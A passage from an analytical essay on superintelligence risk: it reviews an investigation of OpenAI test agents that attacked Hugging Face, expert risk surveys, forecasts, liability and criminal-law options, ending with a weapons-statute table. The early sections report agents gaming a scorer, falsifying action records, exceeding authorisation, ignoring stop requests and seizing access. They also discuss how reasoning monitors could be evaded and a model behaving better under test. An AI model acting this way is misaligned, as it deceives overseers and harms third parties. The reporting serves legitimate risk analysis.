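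METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, carried out the inquiry with a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They divided up the work, gained control of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and took over a research cluster on 19 July. A security alert that day led OpenAI to begin halting the tests.

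The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face only to pass a test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the secret codes that proved success on their tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the codes. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, while OpenAI gives more weight to their search for solutions. Either way, the attack was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

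### Hostile goals, a test score or poor containment

The reports contain little evidence of hostility. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Agents did falsify records of their actions, in small trials that affected about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated reasons always concerned the automated scorer and never the people at OpenAI.

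But many of the agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. When it began, 533 agents were already using the board, and more than 90% of them joined. This makes Thorstad's test of GPT-4o, in which the model refused to give people tumours for the sake of a cure, less reassuring, because these agents could state the moral objection and still carried on. One agent paused because it had no authorisation, then took another agent's "GO" as permission. Some refused, and a few took destructive action to stop others from moving private data.

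Pursuit of a test score explains the events best, and it fits the argument for danger better than hostility would. That argument assumes only that an AI has goals that power would help it achieve, and these agents collected passwords, internet access and administrator rights. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and sought capabilities that might be useful to the group.

The agents' behavior only partly matches the theory. Survival is supposed to be useful to almost any agent, but METR found that many agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances, and several crashed themselves while gathering information for the others. They also got in each other's way, ignored requests to stop and never found a general way to cheat the scorer. They did not act much like a coherent mind with a plan for power. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would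 have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

Poor containment clearly contributed. OpenAI had switched off or never installed many of the protections used in its public products. Its monitoring software reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several earlier signs, and an internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software.

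That result is probably the best news in either report, since it suggests that fairly ordinary precautions work on current models. It also supports the critics of laboratory tests, because a rate that can change a hundredfold with the setup is weak evidence of a model's fixed character. The precautions might not work on a superintelligence, because the monitoring depends on a model writing its real reasoning where people can read it. METR noticed that the agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but did not appear to try to hide their reasoning. A more capable system might hide that too. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers already doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents.

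METR's findings have limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to read most of the transcripts. Copies of Sol made up about 5% of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that Sol had misled it. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work, but it provided computing credits worth about $400,000 and could redact non-public information. METR says it disclosed every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The main facts are still fairly secure, because OpenAI's own account agrees on them and is unflattering to the company.

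Such incidents have not been limited to OpenAI. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Other developers described similar incidents, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek. METR has counted 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, The Decoder reported. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases without knowing how many millions of tasks agents completed over the same period, but the cases do make it difficult to blame one model or one careless team.

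Carlsmith expected visible failures of this kind before any catastrophe, and expected people to respond. OpenAI responded by pausing some training and holding back its largest planned run. One of the METR investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". It does seem to be a major warning shot, but whether it is the last depends on how fast AI improves, and the attack provides little evidence about that.

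### What AI researchers answer when asked

Campaigners and legislators mostly rely on expert opinion to judge the size of the danger. The figures they quote most often come from AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered its general question about how likely it is that progress in AI will one day lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, so the researchers were far from a consensus.

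The newest edition of the survey appeared in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024, so they cannot reflect the incidents of 2026 or anyone's experience with the current models.

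AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues, and about 10% responded. Suppose that everyone who stayed silent would have given a probability below 10%. Then the share of all invited researchers who put the risk at 10% or more would be only about

0.10 × 0.51 ≈ 5%.

If everyone who didn't answer would have given 10% or more, the share would be about 95%. Both assumptions are extreme, but the survey data are not enough to determine where the true share falls between them.

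Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported. If many sceptics did the same, its estimates of the risk are too high. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. The results may also be biased the other way, because some of the most alarmed people work at the leading AI companies, whose researchers publish less than they used to and are probably underrepresented.

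Small changes in the wording of a question can move experts' forecasts by decades. In the latest AI Impacts survey, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date moved to 2098, 56 years later, although the two questions sound nearly equivalent. A group whose answers depend that much on phrasing probably does not have a firm view of the risk of extinction either.

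People also tend to omit the question's wording when they quote the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median as something like a 10% chance that "this technology kills us all". The researchers were also asked about disempowerment, so a respondent who expected everyone to survive under permanent machine rule could have given a high figure. The median is therefore not a 10% chance of death, though the combined figure may be the relevant one for a law that treats both outcomes as existential threats.

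The results of smaller polls depend heavily on who is asked. Palisade published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative. A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60–80%, some respondents thought it was low, and others said too little is known to estimate it, as Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported. Medians exclude people who decline to give a number, although theirs may be the most defensible position.

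Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly half of them expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. These answers are compatible, since someone can expect a good outcome and still see a serious chance of a terrible one.

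### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute asks narrower questions. It also includes superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Its panel answered questions about AI catastrophes in May and June 2026, which it defined as events that kill more than 10% of all people within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability for two scenarios:

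| Pace of AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario comes close to the world that a ban on superintelligence is meant to prevent, so the forecasts for it are more useful to a legislator than an overall average. They also support one part of the argument for danger, because the forecasters think faster progress makes catastrophe about five times as likely by both 2050 and 2100. The forecasters reasoned that governments and societies would have less time to adapt. But the definition of catastrophe fits the subject badly, because it leaves out permanent disempowerment without mass death and includes disasters that would kill a billion people but leave humanity in control.

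In an earlier tournament, the same institute put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Kauk notes that the estimates of superforecasters and specialists in that tournament differed by roughly a factor of ten. The superforecasters' lower estimates deserve some weight because of their forecasting records. But they earned those records on questions that resolve within a few years and resemble past events, and the specialists know more about AI. If the two groups still differed tenfold after months of argument and much evidence, a legislator would face a very different problem depending on which group was right.

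Setting the threshold lower than extinction produces much more alarming headlines. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continues as usual. Such outcomes include a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. The study is useful for deciding which risks to work on first, but it is not evidence about extinction.

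### Hinton and the insiders

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has probably done more than any survey to spread the idea of a 10% risk. In December 2024 he told the BBC that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years at 10–20%. In September 2026 he told BBC Newsnight that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, as reported in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said in that interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it."

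Anyone who quotes the number should include that admission. Hinton's expertise makes him a good judge of whether machines may soon be more capable than people, but it gives him no special insight into what would happen afterwards. Other experts of similar standing disagree with him. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling the technology.

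Several AI company employees also give estimates of 10% or more. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% and called the figure "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported. These employees can see systems that the public cannot, but their jobs give them reasons both to play down the danger and to exaggerate how powerful their products are. Mary Phuong, also of DeepMind, told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

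*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. By November Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, thought there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that this view is an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes, most of whom expect them to be years away. It also describes a small circle in which Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who gave a similarly stark warning, is married to Christiano, so their views should not be counted as independent.

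Much of the new alarm comes from a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. According to Mother Jones, they concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, measured by scores on well-specified tests, and that this was mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

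If the finding holds up, it is the most direct evidence so far for the feedback that Good predicted. But a single doubling is not an intelligence explosion, and it would fit Thorstad's view almost as well as Good's.

### Forecasts without a record

Many sources give a figure of 10%, but their agreement doesn't make it a measurement. The figure refers to several different outcomes: extinction or disempowerment with no deadline, the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and the death of everyone within a decade. People also tend to say 10% when they think something is unlikely but too likely to ignore.

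Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10%, with far less disagreement than among human researchers. The surveys were almost certainly in the models' training data, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgments. Some of the human agreement on 10% may also come from people having read the surveys.

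Ordinary forecasters earn trust by being right often. Weather forecasters who say 10% on a thousand days should see rain on about a hundred of them. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way, and a quiet decade would reveal surprisingly little. Suppose that one forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years, another gives 1%, and a reader trusts them equally. If ten years pass safely, the reader's trust in the more worried forecaster should fall only to

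0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%.

A legislature that waited for one of them to be proved right would wait a very long time, or learn the answer too late to act on it.

Forecasts of smaller disasters can at least be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gives 70%, and the public gives 35%. If such an event occurs, both experts and superforecasters give even odds that it will happen by 2035. Within a decade or so, people may know which forecasters understood AI accidents, but they would still have to guess whether the same forecasters were right about permanently losing control of AI.

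## Why punish the makers, and why fines and lawsuits may not be enough

A legislator who concludes from the forecasts that superintelligence has a 5% chance of being catastrophic still needs a reason to imprison the people who build it. Governments control most dangerous businesses by licensing them, fining them and letting injured people sue, so anyone who wants to go further has to explain why those remedies would fail here. The usual explanation is that a court or regulator can take no more from a company than it owns, while a catastrophe could cost far more than that or leave nobody to collect.

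### Damages that nobody could collect

The threat of a lawsuit makes people careful because they may have to pay for the harm they cause. After extinction nobody would be left to sue or be sued, so the threat has no force in the worst case. It is also weak in disasters that most people survive. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) studied people and companies that cannot pay the full amount a court orders. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to fear a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

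Suppose that a project is worth b to a company, that the company spends x on precautions, that p(x) is the remaining chance of an accident, and that an accident would do harm ℓ. Society gains from the project only if

b > x + p(x)ℓ.

But a company that cares only about its average profit, and whose assets y are smaller than the harm, goes ahead whenever

b > x + p(x)y.

A hypothetical company with $1 trillion in assets is considering a project with a 1% chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $500 billion, but the company can't pay more than it has, so its expected bill is only $10 billion. It would go ahead for a profit of $11 billion, and would refuse to pay $20 billion for a precaution that removed the risk completely.

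A fine has one advantage over a lawsuit, since a regulator can fine a company merely for building the system, before anything goes wrong. But a fine, like a lawsuit, can't take more than the company has. A company that expects superintelligence to be worth more than everything it now owns might rationally gamble the whole company, and a start-up close to bankruptcy has even less to lose. The "corporate death penalty" in the US bill takes everything a company has, but the staff and investors could try again under another name.

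Shavell considers several remedies. A government could require minimum assets or insurance, make parent companies and shareholders pay, or regulate safety directly. The last remedy he considers is criminal liability, which might deter people who would risk their assets but not their freedom, though he adds that prison is costly for society to impose.

### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

The strongest civil alternative comes from the law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could pay compensation. He proposes charging companies for that risk earlier, when one of their systems causes a smaller accident.

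Weil's summary of the paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, begins with strict liability. Under current US law, an injured person generally has to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, and not building the system doesn't count. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat training unpredictable AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers liable for the harm it causes even if they were careful.

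He would then add punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system has a 1% chance of causing an accident that the company can pay for, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a related catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion. Since a court can collect only if the smaller accident happens, it would have to award

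$1 billion / 0.01 = $100 billion

in punitive damages. The company would then face the right expected cost before it built anything, even though nobody could sue after the catastrophe.

Weil would also require insurance that grows with a system's dangerous capabilities. A company could not start training until it had found affordable coverage. This would help with executives who underestimate the danger, because an insurer with money at stake would have to agree with them. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagrees with some of his colleagues, who think lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. He still argued for liability as the "central pillar" in a talk that Harvard Law School announced as *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

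When the catastrophe is extinction, the punitive award can exceed what any company could pay, so the judgment-proof problem returns. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, which puts the loss of eight billion lives at $80 quadrillion. At the same 1-in-10,000 chance, the expected cost is $8 trillion and the punitive award would have to be $800 trillion, more than six times the world's annual output. A company with $1 trillion could cover an extinction risk of only about one in eight million, whereas the forecasts that worry legislators range from 1% to 10%.

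Insurance does not solve this, because an insurer charges for the claims it expects to pay, and it would pay none after extinction. Even for smaller disasters, Shavell found that compulsory insurance works well only if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is and adjust the premium. If it can't, a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care. An insurer would struggle to judge the safety of an AI system that behaves better when it recognises a test, as Claude did in Anthropic's blackmail experiment.

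Weil concedes that his plan would not work well if smaller accidents were rare, or if executives expected them to be. A company might also learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe, so he would reserve punitive damages for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. If a superintelligence caused a catastrophe without useful warning, there would be nothing to sue over beforehand.

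The plan also faces considerable legal obstacles. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on a disaster that did not happen. Weil thinks the change is more likely to come through legislation, which removes some of the plan's practical advantage over a ban. The plan still looks like a good way to handle AI accidents that cost millions or a few billion dollars, whether or not a criminal law covers larger ones.

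### Punishing a risk before it does harm

Criminal law can punish dangerous conduct even when nobody is hurt. A driver who races past a school at 100 miles an hour and hits nobody has behaved just as badly as one who hits a child. Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code of 1962, a template for US state legislatures, defines the offence of reckless endangerment as recklessly doing something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". This was new, Moriarty explains in *Dumb and Dumber*, because earlier laws had covered only particular dangers, such as reckless driving or abandoning a refrigerator in which a child could get trapped.

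The usual reason for punishing endangerment is that luck should not decide who is guilty. A better reason in the case of superintelligence is that a law that punished only actual harm might never apply to anyone.

An endangerment offence also avoids disputes over who caused the harm, because the crime is creating the danger. When two people race their cars and one dies in a crash, US courts disagree about whether the survivor caused the death, because the other driver was also reckless. If prosecutors had to prove that the maker of an AI system caused harm, the maker could similarly blame a user, a thief who stole the model or even the system itself.

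But this comparison supports a much smaller penalty than 20 years. Moriarty found that about 60% of US states had such an offence, and that it was generally a misdemeanour with a maximum of about a year in prison. Some states have harsher penalties, such as New York, where creating a grave risk of death with "depraved indifference to human life" is a class D felony, according to the New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*, and can lead to up to seven years in prison even if no one is hurt. Endangering eight billion people is worse than endangering one, so a longer sentence seems reasonable, but ordinary endangerment law gives no way to calculate how much longer. The penalties for nuclear and biological weapons are a closer match.

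A general endangerment offence would also work poorly here. In *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, Robinson criticises such laws because they define a guilty state of mind without specifying which risks are forbidden. An AI company would learn whether its risk was too high only from a jury's verdict. If the law specified the forbidden system or activity, people would know beforehand what they may not do, provided that the drafters could define it.

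### What the makers have said about the danger

The heads of the leading AI companies have themselves warned that AI could endanger humanity. On 23 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI, if "managed poorly", could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that people "could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Alex Sobel, who sponsors the UK bill, uses such warnings to argue for a ban. In The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he writes that the companies are "recklessly racing" towards a technology that their own chief executives call an extinction risk.

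The Model Penal Code, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, calls people reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so grossly deviates from how a law-abiding person would behave. A negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed. The executives' statements make it hard for them to claim that they never noticed the risk, which makes them more blameworthy than a maker who sincerely thinks the danger is science fiction.

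However, knowing about a risk is different from disregarding it. A surgeon who warns a patient that an operation could be fatal is being honest, not admitting wrongdoing. Amodei's warning was about poorly managed AI, and he thinks Anthropic manages it well. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes his promise that the company would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe.

Unlike the surgeon's patient, though, the people whom a superintelligence would endanger cannot refuse the risk. Their lack of choice seems a stronger reason to blame the makers than anything the makers have said. Mountaineers who accept a 5% chance of death are risking their own lives, but a company that accepts a 5% chance of human extinction is risking everyone else's too.

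The companies would be less to blame if they kept their promises to slow down. According to MeriTalk, Sanders's office said that companies had promised to pause if their systems became too hard to operate safely, but that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. That was a bit unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face, but a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses.

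If prosecutors can use executives' public warnings as evidence of guilt, executives who fear prison will say less, and governments and the public will lose one of their few sources of information about systems they cannot inspect. A legislature could reduce this problem by making it a crime to build the forbidden system, regardless of what the builder believed about the danger. The warnings would then help justify passing the law but would matter much less at trial.

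### Whether prison would deter an executive

Prison affects the people who make the decisions, while a fine on a company falls mostly on its shareholders. Even a fine on an executive may not hurt much, since the company can often make up the loss with a higher salary or a bonus, but it cannot serve a prison sentence for the executive. The effect of the US bill's 20-year maximum also depends on the chance of conviction, however.

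The economist Gary Becker put the two together in his 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment*. In his model, people break the law if they expect to gain more than they lose, and the loss they expect is

expected penalty = chance of punishment × severity.

Take an executive facing 20 years, with invented chances of conviction. At 5%, the expected penalty is

0.05 × 20 = 1 year,

and at 50% it is

0.50 × 20 = 10 years.

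If the chance of conviction stayed at 5%, the same expected penalty of 10 years would require a 200-year sentence. Nobody can serve that, so once a sentence is long, a government that wants more deterrence has to catch and convict more offenders.

Becker's simple formula still overstates how well long sentences deter, because people care less about the distant future. Suppose the executive minds each year in prison 10% less than the year before it. Ten years then feel like about 6.5, and 20 years feel like about 8.8. Doubling the sentence from 10 to 20 years adds only about 35% to the expected penalty, whereas doubling the chance of conviction doubles it.

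In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research and concluded that the certainty of punishment deters crime much more consistently than its severity. He found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost. One study he discusses, by David Lee and Justin McCrary, found that young offenders' rate of offending in Florida hardly changed when they turned 18 and became liable to much harsher adult sentences.

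These findings may not apply to the head of an AI company. Much of the research is about burglary, assault and drug crime, which people often commit young, in a hurry or drunk. An executive plans years ahead, pays lawyers to read new laws and has a career and reputation to lose. The severity of punishment may therefore matter more to executives than to teenagers in Florida. But planning ahead also makes executives better at estimating whether they will get caught, so there is no good reason to think the certainty of being caught matters less to them.

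Nagin notes that the evidence on certainty of punishment is almost entirely about the chance of getting caught, not the chance of conviction. A large training run needs a data centre, a lot of electricity and many employees who might talk, so a project on today's scale would be hard to hide from its own government. Convicting a rich defendant with excellent lawyers, over a technology the jury barely understands, would be much harder than finding the project. An AI executive might therefore face a high chance of investigation and still expect to stay out of prison.

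Unlike burglars, the makers of superintelligence may believe that success would give them enormous wealth or put them beyond the reach of any court. If so, they will treat the chance of conviction afterwards as close to zero. To deter them, the penalty has to apply before they succeed, which is a good argument for criminalizing precursors and attempts as well as the finished system. Some makers may also be so convinced of the benefits that they would accept prison.

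Prison would probably deter an AI company's staff more than its leaders. An engineer can earn a good living on legal AI projects and won't become a billionaire if an illegal one works, so even a 5% chance of a long sentence doesn't seem worth risking. A chief executive can't build superintelligence without staff. The people easiest to deter may be less to blame than the people in charge, but a law can protect staff who refuse or report illegal work without threatening all of them with 20 years in prison.

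People who really expected a superintelligence to kill them would not need the threat of prison to stop them from building it, but most makers presumably think they will succeed. A criminal law can deter these optimists in a way that liability cannot. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million will expect to pay almost nothing in damages for it, but still faces prison if caught building the system, whether or not it turns out to be dangerous.

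### Good intentions and worse rivals

Defenders of the makers can point out that they are trying to do good. Altman told the Security Council that AI could help people discover medicines and improve healthcare and education, as Zee News reported in *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*. Good intentions separate him from a terrorist, and a court should consider them when sentencing, but they do not rule out recklessness, which does not require a wish to hurt anyone. In one of Moriarty's cases, a man wanted to know what it felt like to be shot in a bulletproof vest, and a friend shot him to help him find out, but the flak jacket he was wearing was not bulletproof.

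The potential benefits of superintelligence are a better objection to punishment than its makers' good intentions, because the Model Penal Code punishes only unjustifiable risks. An ambulance driver, for example, may go through a red light. If superintelligence would cure most diseases, some people would accept a small chance of disaster. But a company that stands to make a fortune is badly placed to make that decision for everyone else. According to Mint, Altman himself said that the industry must not take too much risk just because the benefits seem "too great and important to slow down".

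Some makers say they have to build superintelligence because somebody worse will otherwise build it first. Criminal law has a version of this defence. Under the Model Penal Code's "choice of evils" rule, a person may break the law to prevent a greater harm, unless the legislature clearly meant to exclude that excuse. Defendants charged with a crime of recklessness also cannot use the defence if they recklessly helped to create the emergency. A company that has spent years speeding up the race might therefore find it hard to use.

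As a moral argument, the excuse depends on how likely the rival is to succeed. Suppose a careful maker's superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 30% chance. (These figures are invented, and they assume that whoever finishes first can stop the other.) Going first makes the world safer only if the rival would otherwise have more than a one-in-three chance of finishing, because

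1/3 × 30% = 10%.

If the government enforced a ban against both companies, the rival's chance would fall well below that, so the excuse would mostly fail within one country. The excuse is much stronger if the rival is in a country without a ban. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can control a superintelligence built with current techniques, the careful maker's 10% figure is wrong and nobody gains by going first.

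Each company can also use the excuse against all the others, so the excuse can sustain a race that none of them wants. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told the Security Council that the race results from the companies' choices and is "not a law of nature", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Altman came close to agreeing when he warned that a company or country that believes only it can be trusted with AI can use that belief "to justify almost anything else", according to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*. He was talking about the concentration of power, but his warning applies just as well to this excuse.

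### Small contributions

Thousands of people contribute to a frontier model, and most of them could truthfully say that the project would have gone ahead without them. Criminal law already excuses many small contributions. Moriarty explains that accomplices generally have to intend to help the crime happen. Lawyers have long argued about whether a shopkeeper is an accomplice if he sells sugar to someone he knows will use it to make illegal whiskey. On the orthodox view, a person who helps only recklessly is not an accomplice. These limits would protect the electricity company, and probably the technician who repairs the cooling system.

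Being replaceable should not protect the people who run the project. A getaway driver is guilty even if the robbers could easily have found another driver. A small share of a huge risk can also be very large. If 1,000 people together create a 5% chance of killing eight billion, the expected toll is 400 million deaths, or 400,000 for each of the 1,000.

Courts should not sentence engineers based on an equal share of the expected deaths, because that figure makes a junior programmer look worse than almost any murderer in history. What each person knew and could have stopped matters more. The heaviest penalties therefore make sense for executives, directors and senior scientists who could have stopped the project and chose not to.

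### Disputed and tiny probabilities

Experts' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten or more, so it is natural to feel uneasy about imprisoning people over a risk that half of them might call exaggerated. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same Security Council meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it through new global institutions, as Borenstein and Peltz reported.

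Legislatures do, however, ban risky behaviour that usually causes no harm. Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anybody. A chemist who is sure that a basement full of explosives is safe still needs a licence. If a law clearly defines the forbidden act beforehand, people who think the danger is exaggerated can obey it and campaign to change it. They would have a much stronger complaint if prosecutors charged them under a general endangerment law for work that had been legal when they started.

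The severity of the penalty should still depend on the strength of the evidence. A legislator who puts the risk at 5% can reasonably support prison terms, while one who puts it at 0.01% might do better to support licences and the punitive damages Weil proposes.

If a possible harm is large enough, though, multiplying it by its probability can justify almost anything. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths. By that reasoning, a government could imprison a physicist for an unusual experiment, or a mathematician for publishing a theorem that might someday help build a dangerous machine. Opponents of a ban on superintelligence are right to reject this kind of argument.

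The case for punishing the makers doesn't have to rely on tiny probabilities. The Model Penal Code requires the risk itself to be substantial, so a prosecutor cannot make up for a negligible probability by pointing to an enormous harm. A 5% chance is 50 million times larger than one in a billion. Even the 0.3% that results from lowering two of the steps in Carlsmith's estimate to 10% is three million times larger. Few people would board an aeroplane with a 0.3% chance of crashing.

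If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, the calculation would also support contradictory policies. Banning superintelligence might have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction too, perhaps by preventing a discovery that would have stopped a pandemic. Legislators cannot tell which of two such remote chances is larger. If they want to imprison people, they should therefore be able to explain how the disaster would happen and point to evidence that at least some of the steps are plausible. They can do this for an AI system that ignores its instructions and breaks into other companies' computers.

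## How existing law punishes makers of weapons of mass destruction and human clones

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, justify their US bill's 20-year maximum prison term by calling it "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". That claim is easy to check against the weapons statutes, which are also the closest existing thing to a law against building something that could kill millions of people.

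The American offences in the table come from the U.S. Code, the collected federal statutes. For one section, the table uses OpenJurist's copy, *18 USC 832*. The French penalties come from a health minister's 2006 reply to a member of parliament, in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 101991*.

| Offence | Forbidden act | Mental state | Minimum | Maximum | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
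| Atomic weapons (42 U.S. Code § 2122, penalties in § 2272(b)) | Helping to develop, making, acquiring, possessing, exporting or using one | Knowingly | 25 years | Life | The government's own weapons programme |
| Unlicensed nuclear facilities (42 U.S. Code § 2272(a)) | Making, possessing or using a reactor or production facility without a licence | Willfully | None | 10 years; life with intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation | Licence holders; government military work |
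| Nuclear materials (18 U.S. Code § 831) | Possessing, using or transferring them without authority where death, serious injury or major damage is likely | Intentionally | None | 20 years; life for some offences that cause death or serious injury | Armed forces in war; state military forces on official duty |
| Foreign weapons programmes (18 USC 832(a), from OpenJurist) | Joining or supporting a terrorist power's nuclear or other mass-destruction programme | Willfully joining or knowingly supporting | None | 20 years | None |
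| Biological weapons (18 U.S. Code § 175) | Developing, making, stockpiling or possessing a germ or toxin for use as a weapon | Knowingly | None | Life; 10 years for possession with no reasonable peaceful purpose | Protective, research and other peaceful purposes |
| Smallpox virus (18 U.S. Code § 175c) | Making, synthesizing, acquiring, possessing or using it | Knowingly | 25 years | Life | Work under the US health secretary's authority |
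| Chemical weapons (18 U.S. Code §§ 229, 229A) | Developing, making, acquiring, possessing or using one | Knowingly | None; life if someone dies | Any term of years; death if someone dies | Peaceful uses; officials holding weapons for destruction; people seizing one in an emergency |
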